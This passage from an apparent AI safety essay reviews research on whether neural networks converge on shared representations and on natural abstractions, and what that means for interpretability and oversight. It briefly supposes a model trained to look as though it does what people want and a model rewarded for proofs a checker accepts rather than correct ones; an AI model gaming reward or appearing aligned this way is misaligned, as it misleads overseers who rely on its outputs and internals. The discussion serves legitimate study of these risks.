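In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by letting models search for neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between the vision model DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA language model fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. In their example, a vision model finds a car in the same pose as the one in the picture, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two choices don't match even though both are sensible.

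Agreement remained stable as the collection grew when k was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced fine-grained agreement, and the trend towards greater agreement in more capable models was much weaker on a million items.

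In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection and so test finer distinctions. Even so, agreement on those finer distinctions is still low. When they enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384, median agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Agreement fell much more slowly between pairs of vision models, and hardly at all between copies of a small language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points. The low fine-grained agreement between vision and language models is therefore a poor guide to how well two language models agree, although the Pythia copies are a very favourable case because they had the same design.

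### Whether the agreement is only local

CKA is a global measure that depends on the sizes of similarities, while the neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences by using a global measure that ignores sizes. It compared networks by their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs, and counted the links shared by two networks' trees, regardless of their length. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration, which suggests that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

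They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. Each shared link counted for

exp(−|log(D_A/D_B)| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ, in this formula, sets how strict the comparison is. At τ = 0.1 a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent counts for 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 it counts for almost nothing. Average agreement fell to between 35 and 39 per cent of its original level at the first setting and to about 6 per cent at the second, with little difference between the local and global measures. Some fall was inevitable, since a stricter rule can only lower the score, but the trend with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related much more than on the distances between them.

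The evidence about distances is stronger than the evidence for global agreement. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the links the vision and language models shared, so the overlap mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than expected by chance, but their overlap had no established trend with model size.

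### Can the correction hide real convergence?

Shi and colleagues explain such disagreements by arranging tests of similarity by strength in a lattice. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest test requires all distances to match. A weaker one requires only the order of the distances to match. The tests below that split into two branches, one for neighbours and one for spanning trees, and two networks can pass a test on one branch but fail a test on the other. On this account, studies of the same models reach different conclusions partly because they use tests of different strength.

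The procedure around a test can affect the result as much as the test itself. For CKA, the calibration threshold depends on the highest chance score among all pairs of layers. That score depends on the layers' effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary substantially. The layers that set the threshold may not be the ones that match best. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so calibration reverses the increase with model size.

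Shi and colleagues found that calibration greatly reduced or reversed the rank correlation between CKA and model size in three of the four language model families. The correlation fell from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. In the Pythia family, where raw scores grew faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared layers chosen in advance, at mid depth or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

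That conclusion seems right, but their results do not establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so a perfect rising order would occur by chance one time in six. The two groups also disagree about CKA computed with an estimator that removes the chance component. Calibration eliminated its trend in the first study but changed it by at most 0.06 in the second. This may be because the first study pooled all the language models and measured the trend against capability, while the second measured it against size within each family.

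Even the neighbour score depends on such choices. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. After subtracting the chance level, the correlation between the BLOOMZ models' size and their mid-depth neighbour scores was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it.

Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because its width and depth stay the same. But training could still change the effective dimension of its layers, and therefore the chance level of CKA.

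### Which kinds of agreement recur when training is repeated

People who want to reuse an interpretation need agreement that recurs reliably, and a single pair of existing models may agree by chance. Shi and colleagues first studied this in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. As in Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, the task determines the internal representation only up to an invertible matrix. Under plain gradient descent, this matrix depended largely on the random starting weights. At each finite sample size, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the tolerances set in advance. Either weight decay or a small initialisation made agreement reliable with 4,096 or more examples.

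Weight decay can lead repeated runs of one design on similar data to the same solution. This is consistent with the proof in *Neural Thermodynamics* that weight decay prevents universal representations, because the proof compares networks that receive the data in different forms.

The training objective also affects convergence. Shi and colleagues prove that in an idealised model, two contrastive objectives put the distances between inputs in the same order but give them different sizes. Their computations confirmed this, although matching the full order for eight inputs took about 17 billion training examples. The prediction failed in ordinary image networks. In all 64 pairs trained with the two objectives on 500,000 images, even the neighbours differed. In the pretrained vision and language models, too, allowing for differences in distance that preserve order explained almost none of the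 mismatch left after a simple rescaling and shift.

These results suggest caution about reinforcement learning, which changes both the objective and the training procedure. Shi and colleagues consider a task with three features, in which a run can end in one of two arrangements depending on where it starts. If a run has probability q of starting on one side of the dividing point, two runs end in the same arrangement with probability q² + (1 − q)², which falls to 0.5 when q is 0.5. This is a toy task, but it illustrates how competent training runs could fail to converge.

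### Agreement in linear structure

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* gives a possible explanation for networks that share neighbours but not distances. It models the representation of an object X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise.

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the object has, such as being an animal or being red, and it is the same for every network. M(X) gives the strength of each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, and A assigns each attribute a direction in the activations. Objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in any good network, but the distances between them depend on the strengths and directions, which differ between networks.

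To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of 32 to 128 features from a dictionary of 16,384. The neighbour score was usually higher for these sparse descriptions than for the original vectors, especially between vision and language models. The few exceptions were mostly pairs of models for the same kind of data. When the researchers matched features one to one across models, the match was thousands of standard deviations better than after shuffling. That rules out chance, but in a large dataset even a very small resemblance can be highly statistically significant. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems.

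The account also predicts less agreement about things that networks have rarely seen, because their estimates of those things are noisier. Language models and text-embedding models did agree more about common English words than rare ones. This is inconvenient for an overseer, since unusual concepts may be the ones that most need checking.

### What an interpreter could carry from one model to another

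Suppose someone has found a direction in model A that stands for debt and wants to use that work on model B. What carries over depends on which version of convergence is true.

| What the models share | What would carry over | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| All inner products | Directions and the detectors built on them, after a rotation | Knowledge of how the model uses them |
| Only the order of distances | Groupings at every scale and comparisons such as "closer to a loan than to a gift" | Cut-off values that depend on exact distances |
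| Only neighbours | Labels for an input, guessed from labelled examples near it | Directions, strengths and the arrangement of distant concepts |
| The same sparse attributes | Names of features, matched by the inputs that activate them | The features' directions and strengths |

The first row describes the strong Platonic version. If the vectors in two networks have identical inner products, some rotation turns one set into the other, and the interpreter could find that rotation by running the same inputs through both networks. The corrected measurements give little support for an exact match.

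Under the Aristotelian version, the interpreter could label an input in model B by looking up its neighbours in model A, but the labels would be only as reliable as the match between the two models' neighbours. In the original experiments, the models shared at best 1.6 of every ten neighbours. At that rate most neighbours would differ, though they might still belong to the right broad category. The interpreter might then be able to tell that a passage concerns money, but not whether the model intends to repay a debt.

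Shared attributes would be the most useful form of convergence that the evidence supports, because an interpreter could reuse a feature's name without assuming that its direction is the same across models. The interpreter would still have to train a sparse autoencoder on each model and match the features, and some would have no match. Even autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts share only some of their features, according to work that Shi and colleagues cite. The unmatched features tend to lie in subspaces that recur, so an interpreter might be able to reuse the subspace but would have to identify the individual features in it again.

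## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis add?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis does not mention people, and similarity scores compare networks only with one another. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would mean that people and networks should form similar concepts. Wentworth argues from physics that most details of an object never affect anything far away, so a mind with limited memory does best to track the few that do.

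### Three claims

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away.
2. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
3. Human-compatibility: these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

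The claims can fail separately. The world might allow compact summaries, but different minds might choose different ones, or AI systems might converge on summaries that people do not use. Wentworth regards the first and third claims as empirical and hopes theorems will settle much of the second.

One of his examples is a gear. It contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Another example, balls bouncing around a closed box, shows why other details become useless for prediction. Small uncertainties about the balls' positions grow with every collision, until only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box still help.

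Wentworth's telephone theorem makes part of this precise. Suppose X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … is a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before it, like a message whispered along a row of people. The information that X_t contains about X₀ cannot increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. The information that remains in the limit passes from one variable to the next without loss. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth called this a core result for worlds like ours, where things interact directly only with their neighbours. He also said the mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge.

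His evidence for convergence is mostly informal. Babies learn a word such as "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort images into two groups, so they must already favour certain categories. Many neural networks also have a single unit or direction that responds to trees. The example of babies is good evidence that people share concepts, but people also share a kind of brain, which might explain why. The networks are weak evidence for the third claim because they learned from photographs and text that people had made.

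### When one mind's concept can be found in another's

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations. Two agents can make identical predictions using different latent variables, so agreement about predictions does not guarantee shared concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of another agent Bob's, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

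They divide what the agents observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and define two properties that a latent variable Λ can have.

- Λ mediates if the parts are independent once Λ is known: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Λ is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Anyone can estimate it from any modest-sized chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

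The main theorem concerns two latent variables. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an algebraic proof. One way to see it is through the inequality

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known. Since Λ′ can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone, any remaining uncertainty would be about something they still share. But Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so they share no information once Λ is known, and no uncertainty about Λ′ remains.

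The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ share once Λ is known, and let ε_red be the larger of the uncertainties about Λ′ that remain when only X₁ or only X₂ is known. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to Alice and Bob by assuming that both divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, assign the same probabilities to every combination of values, and have latent variables that mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural. The "if" part follows directly from the theorem. For the "only if" part, they note that Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable would then have to be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could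 also use X₂, so hers would have to be a function of X₂ alone as well.

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either one alone. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if the world contained many natural latents, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why real systems might use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a predictor that can pass on only a little information should use it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so it suits a system that must work even when some of its inputs are lost. They offer these points as intuitions, without proof.

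### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose a coin comes up heads with unknown probability p, and every value of p is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500.

The bias p mediates exactly between the two halves, because anyone who knows p learns nothing about one half from the other. Each half also gives an estimate of p. If p is near 0.5, the standard error of each estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.022, so the two estimates usually differ by no more than a few hundredths. For similar reasons, Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as approximately a natural latent between the first 500 and last 500 of 1,000 rolls.

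The exact value of p has endless decimal places, and 500 flips cannot determine them. The latent variable therefore has to be rounded to be redundant, but the rounded value no longer mediates exactly. The table gives both errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The halves share about 3.4 bits when p is unknown.

| Latent variable | Uncertainty about it after seeing one half | Information the halves still share once it is known |
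|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | Unlimited | None |
| Which of ten equal bands the bias is in | About 0.4 bits | About 0.6 bits |
| Whether the bias is above 0.5 | About 0.06 bits | About 2.5 bits |

More flips would allow narrower bands, but the trade-off would remain. An earlier post, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, describes a weaker version of redundancy, which requires only that dropping any one part loses little information. The exact bias meets that standard, since 999 flips are nearly as informative as 1,000, but the guarantee for Alice and Bob needs the stricter version.

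Suppose that Alice's concept is whether the coin favours heads, and that Bob's latent variable mediates exactly. The theorem limits the uncertainty about Alice's concept, given Bob's latent variable, to 2 × 0.06, or about 0.12 bits out of 1. (Wentworth and Lorell get the same figure in a similar example, with 1,000 flips in each half and the median flip as the concept.) If Alice uses the ten bands, the limit is about 0.9 bits out of 3.3. Even in this favourable example, the guarantee is weaker for fine concepts than for coarse ones.

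### Loose definitions and missing tests

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, before the theorem about Alice and Bob appeared. They wrote full proofs of two results he had only sketched, including the telephone theorem, and raised several objections.

One objection is that the definitions depend on how someone divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that fact is redundant. A physicist could instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the redundancy can then disappear. Wentworth replied that things in our universe interact locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. The critics were not persuaded, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable in physics. The theorem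 about Alice and Bob does not settle this, since it assumes that they already agree on how to divide the system into variables.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the results concern information, not how a mind encodes it. Scrambling a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse loses no information, yet nobody could read the result. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it. He also said on AXRP that an optimal strategy could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, so optimal behaviour alone does not guarantee recognisable structure inside a system. He expects that structure to come from training that favours robust solutions. The gap remains in the 2025 theorem, which shows that a function from Bob's latent variable to Alice's exists, but not that anyone could find or compute it.

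Wentworth also accepted two criticisms of the mathematics. The first was that the telephone theorem describes what information survives over unlimited distances, while most useful concepts apply over limited ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. The error bounds in the later theorem substantially answer this criticism. The second was that no theorem showed the surviving summaries to be low-dimensional. Wentworth conceded that he had overstated this claim when he called it basically proven.

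The most serious complaint was that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He answered that he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, not to produce a proof that would convince others. That may be a sensible way to do research, but it gives outsiders little reason to become more confident in the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell have since cited Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common representations. The corrected measurements give weaker support, because they mostly show agreement about which inputs are neighbours and do not compare networks with people.

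### Whether concepts depend on senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and someone who has never encountered a laptop will have no concept of one. A system with unlimited memory could do without summaries that a system with less memory would need.

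To isolate the effect of goals, the writer imagines a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels, which start in a random pattern. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square. Both players have the same senses and must use short programs. The writer expects A to form the concepts of top half and bottom half, and B to form the concepts of rim and centre.

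Wentworth replied that minds need to share an environment, but not senses. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but still came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. He said minds don't need similar goals either, and that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He did require that the goals reward fairly general abilities and that the system acquire them. He expects a narrow agent to use only some of the natural abstractions in its environment, drawn from the same discrete set that other agents use.

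The pixel game does not meet his condition, so it does not refute the claim about general agents, but it is harder to reconcile with what he says about narrow ones. In a random starting pattern, one pixel gives no information about another, so the only natural latent over the pixels is a constant. "Top half" is therefore not a natural abstraction of the starting grid, and player A would learn it only because the scoring rewards it. One commenter suggests counting the scoring rules as part of the environment. If A and B played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. But if rewards are part of the environment, agents trained separately on different rewards have different environments, and the hypothesis gives less reason to expect them to share concepts.

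Wentworth's condition also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always say that an agent that failed to converge was not general enough. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to define "general enough" before examining the agents' concepts.

### When two agents do not predict the same things

The theorem only requires Alice and Bob to agree about X₁ and X₂. It still holds if Bob also predicts things that Alice ignores, or if they disagree about everything else.

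The guarantee can fail if Bob does not need to predict the relation between the two parts. Suppose Bob sees the first 500 flips and bets on one later flip. His best policy is to bet on whichever side has come up more often, so he needs to remember only one bit. That bit does not mediate between the halves, because they still share about 2.5 bits of information once it is known. If Alice's concept is the ten bands, Bob's bit leaves her with about 2.4 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and she can recover nothing more from him.

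Translation in the other direction still works, so Alice can work out Bob's summary from the exact bias. This is because the bias mediates and Bob's summary is very nearly redundant, since either half of the flips would almost always give the same answer. The result is somewhat reassuring if Alice is a person and Bob is an AI trained on reward. A person who understands the situation fully enough could express the AI's concept, even though the AI lacks some of the person's. But this holds only if the AI's concept is redundant. If the AI relies on a cue that appears in just one part of what it observes, as it might when it learns a shortcut, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a person has an equivalent concept.

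Alice and Bob might also predict the same variables but assign them slightly different probabilities. The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of its authors acknowledged that it does not tolerate errors in agreement. He mentioned a version based on Solomonoff's theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, as a partial solution. Any two trained networks will differ slightly in their predictions, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. A commenter in the same discussion objects that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data do not determine, such as, perhaps, whether a friend is sincere. A concept like that is not redundant over the observations, so an AI could predict every observation perfectly without having the concept.

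### Why the 70 per cent estimate is about prediction

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimated a chance of perhaps 70 per cent that many kinds of system, including neural networks, would come to contain "a simple embedding of human values" if "trained for predictive power". An embedding here is the way a model encodes something internally, and a simple one might be a single direction in its activations. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain trees but no simple embedding of "tree". Real networks cannot handle that much detail, so Wentworth expects them to use summaries. He was less sure about human values than about trees, because values are properties of people rather than objects in their own right. In a later comment he gave a higher estimate, at least 85 per cent, for the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he remained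 less certain about values themselves.

The condition about predictive power matters because accurate prediction leads to mediation. Suppose a network receives X₁, computes activations g(X₁), and uses only these to assign a probability to each possible X₂. If the probabilities are correct, X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once the activations are known, so the activations mediate between X₁ and X₂. By the theorem, they therefore determine any concept, including a person's, that is redundant over the two parts. In the coin example, a network that gives the correct probability for each possible number of heads in the last 500 flips must keep the exact number of heads in the first 500. Maximising reward need not lead to mediation, as Bob's bet shows.

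Wentworth estimated the next stage of training separately. If a predictive model already had a simple embedding of human values, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that supervised or reinforcement learning built on it would produce an aligned system by using that embedding. He thought the most likely failure was that training would optimise the system to look as though it was doing what people wanted. These lower figures are about what a system would aim at, since a model could keep a readable representation of human values without acting on it. The 70 per cent figure applies to something like a base model, and Wentworth gave no estimate for an agent that learns from reward alone.

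## Does convergence imply that people can read the result?

The hope that convergence will keep AI systems readable takes four steps:

1. Capable models come to resemble one another.
2. What they have in common resembles human concepts.
3. A person with the right tools can decode those concepts from the activations.
4. The decoded concepts reveal what the system is aiming at.

Each of the four steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. The first step holds only in part, because the corrected measurements mostly show agreement about which inputs are neighbours.

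### From resembling each other to resembling people

Adversarial examples show that models can share features that people do not perceive. An image classifier can do well on ordinary test pictures even when it was trained on pictures altered so that only patterns meaningless to people still match the labels. Classifiers with other architectures can learn from the same patterns. These patterns are real regularities in photographs, so networks converge on them for much the same reason that they converge on other features.

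Some evidence suggests that models also resemble people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models with brain scans. In most of them, volunteers read, listened or watched in a scanner, and a model processed the same material. The researchers fitted a linear map to predict the brain's responses from the model's activations. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is called the brain score. Several studies found higher scores for larger models, and the reviewers think the evidence as a whole supports the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

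Part of the trend with size may come from the method. A larger model gives the linear map more numbers to work with, so the map may predict better even if the model has learned nothing relevant. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues counted only what trained models added over untrained ones of the same design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's exposure to language, came close to the highest scores, and that further gains in predicting text did not raise the scores. Other studies, however, found resemblance that word-level information and skill at prediction could not explain. There is therefore fairly good evidence that language models resemble brains, but much weaker evidence that the resemblance grows as they improve.

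The brain score can also miss concepts in a model that an overseer would want to know about. The linear map runs from the model to the brain, so it can ignore anything in the model that does not help to predict a brain response. A model with every human concept and a thousand alien ones could score as well as a model with only the human concepts.

### Learning from people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might resemble people because they copy them. Copying would be a much less general explanation than the structure of the world, and one way to test it is to look at systems that learn without human text.

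*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) compared nine vision models with human behaviour. It measured how clearly each model's features separated objects and how well the model predicted people's reaction times in a perceptual task. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.95 across the models. The models that came closest to people were trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels, while models trained on human labels came less close. A model can therefore resemble human perception in some ways without being trained on human words.

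These models still learned from pictures that people took, and people choose what to photograph and usually put it near the middle of the frame. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes the 1.7 billion images behind the model DINOv3 as human-centric. To study the effect of subject matter, its researchers also trained versions of the model on cell and satellite images. Even these images come from instruments that people built to look at things they considered important. Grouping the parts of an object together is also a basic perceptual skill, and we can infer little from success at it about concepts such as debt or sincerity.

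Someone overseeing a base model hardly needs to know why its concepts resemble human ones, since a concept copied from people is as readable as one discovered independently. The reason becomes important once a model starts to learn from something other than people. If the structure of the world produced the resemblance, it should persist through training that uses no human text and has a program check the answers. If imitation produced it, that training removes the source. A model that starts from human text may keep what it has already learned, but the reward doesn't require its new concepts to be human. Researchers have found concepts beyond human knowledge in a chess system that learned by playing against itself.

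López-Cardona and colleagues report that training on instructions raised brain scores by an average of 6 per cent in one study, while another found no significant benefit after allowing for model size. These results suggest that further training need not reduce a model's resemblance to the brain. However, this kind of training is usually supervised fine-tuning, which still uses human data, so the results do not test what happens when reward replaces imitation.

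### Olah's curve

A model with human-like concepts could still be hard to read, and how hard could change as models grow stronger. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, reports a conjecture by Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views. The conjecture is a curve that plots a model's legibility against its strength.

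- The simplest models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, has one coefficient for each input.
- Somewhat stronger models are harder to read, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes.
- Legibility then rises as models gain the capacity for crisper concepts, until they reach about human level.
- Beyond that point it falls again. The concepts are still crisp, but they are increasingly alien to people.

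Hubinger suggests that the final fall may occur only because the curve assumes a human overseer. An overseer whose abilities were amplified, for instance by other AI systems, might be able to keep up.

Some evidence from image models supports the first fall and the rise. Olah gives examples in a comment on a later post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* He says a network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer between input and output, and very hard if it has one. Large networks for similar tasks are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, an image classifier, is noticeably easier still, and its successor InceptionV1 is easier again. Olah says these observations are not systematic, he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017, and people should not take it too seriously.

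Olah also lists explanations that don't involve confused concepts. The weaker networks may have memorised quirks of small datasets. They may also have used more superposition, storing more features than they have units, so that each unit takes part in several features. He thinks superposition is the main difficulty in language models.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve applies to language models. In an exchange quoted in the same post, he says that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, the opposite of what researchers found with images. The post's writer replies that large language models may not have come out of the valley yet. That is possible, but a defender could say the same of any model that is hard to read, which makes the conjecture hard to test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision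 Models*, a paper linked by a commenter, tested how well people could interpret vision models. Neither larger models nor models trained on larger datasets were easier to interpret, which counts against the curve's rise even for images.

The horizontal axis is also a problem, because a model can be far above human level at one task and below it at another. If the final fall is real, it may come at different times in different subjects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could push a model's mathematical concepts beyond what people understand while leaving its concepts of furniture unchanged.

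Developers could also design models to be readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a module for explicit concepts to two kinds of language model. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, all four of its measures of interpretability improved with scale, and the module had only a small, steady effect on how efficiently the models learned. This is encouraging, but it does not show that ordinary networks become readable without being designed for it.

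Fully interpreting a network may also take enormous work. Olah compares it to turning a program back into source code, and expects the result could be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He thinks people could understand it with enough effort. His team proposed the auditing game as a direct test of whether interpretability tools are good enough. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another must find the alteration using only those tools, without looking at the network's errors. Two models can have a high similarity score even if no one can win this game on either.

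### How alien the concepts might be

Yudkowsky has long expected the second step to fail, which would make the third nearly impossible. In a passage quoted in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he writes that an AI does not think with human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He says little inside GPT-3 would translate into comprehensible human thinking even if people could see past the numbers.

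In the same post, Wentworth says that if this were right, interpretability would find at best some weak correlations that fail in new situations, and better tools would not help. An AI also could not reliably follow instructions, because it would have no faithful version of what the words mean. He calls this picture oversimplified. He thinks that, more realistically, a translation exists but is very long in the AI's own terms, so developers would need great precision to instil it. If natural abstraction holds, most human concepts have a short translation, and all these methods become possible again.

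Yudkowsky's reply to the post is considerably milder than the passage Wentworth quotes. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects some overlap with human concepts wherever the AI is purely predicting the natural world. He expects less overlap for concepts about what the AI can do, and much less for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. He gives the example of "easy to understand", a concept an AI might lack because ease is not a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like human effort.

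This graded view is easier to reconcile with the evidence on convergence, which comes almost entirely from networks that predict or classify. It is also less reassuring about reinforcement learning than about pretraining, because reward trains a model to act, and Yudkowsky expects concepts about action to match human ones less well.

Natural abstraction can also support the opposite forecast, that stronger models will be easier to read. If models have confused concepts because they lack capacity, and the best concepts are ones that people also use, then improving a model should bring its concepts closer to human ones. The rising part of Olah's curve fits this forecast. The assumption that people already use the best concepts is plausible for trees but not for physics, where people have replaced their concepts several times.

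*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that everyday concepts such as dogs and tables will stay recognisable, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. It predicts that theoretical concepts will become alien, because they improve as science advances. People could perhaps learn some of these concepts, but this could be hard, just as a physicist who travelled back to the year 500 would struggle to explain how a radio works.

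The essay's third kind, specialised concepts, is the most relevant to reward. Nobody would group pieces of wood under the concept "pawn" without chess, so the purpose comes before the concept. Reinforcement learning gives a model purposes of this sort, some of which may not correspond to anything people do. According to the essay, advanced systems are likely to invent many specialised concepts for subjects that people have not yet conceptualised.

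A useful AI system has to share some concepts with people. Without them, it could not learn from human scientific writing and would have to repeat centuries of experiments. Any system that learns from human text therefore benefits from keeping some translation between its own concepts and English. But that translation could be accurate for the subjects in the text without covering concepts the system forms later, when it is trained to earn reward.

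### What a matching vector represents

Decoding an activation requires saying what it represents, and one philosophical objection is that similarity between networks cannot determine this. *The Concept of Representation in ML* bases the objection on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a state of a system occurs whenever a dog is present, but is also sometimes caused by a horse in poor light. These correlations are consistent with the state representing dogs and sometimes being mistaken, but also with it representing "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and never being mistaken.

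If two networks have this state and respond to the same horses, every measure of representational alignment will give them a perfect score. The score shows that they group the same inputs together, but not which description is right. The paper concludes that evidence of alignment alone cannot establish what models represent.

Some philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. They hold that a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal with dogs, even if horses sometimes trigger it. Older versions of this theory derive the function from evolutionary history, which would mean that states in AI systems have no content. Nicholas Shea's version allows a state to acquire its function through learning and feedback, as the system settles into patterns of success. How later parts of the system use the state also matters. The paper therefore recommends studying the causal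 mechanisms inside a network and the tasks they serve.

If what an activation represents depends on how the model uses it, reinforcement learning could change what it represents without changing the activation itself. For example, a direction in a base model might respond to correct proofs. It would also respond to proofs that an automatic checker would accept, because in the training text these are almost always the same proofs. If developers then reward the model for accepted proofs, later layers could learn to use the direction to produce them. On a view like Shea's, the direction may now represent what the checker accepts. A comparison with the base model could show no drift, but an interpreter who still labeled the direction "correct proof" would misread the model whenever the checker made a mistake.

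Despite this objection, researchers may still be able to decode the activation. They can show the model a false proof that the checker accepts, or alter the activation and watch what the model does. These tests examine how one particular model uses the activation, so similarity between models cannot replace them.

### One world model, opposite goals

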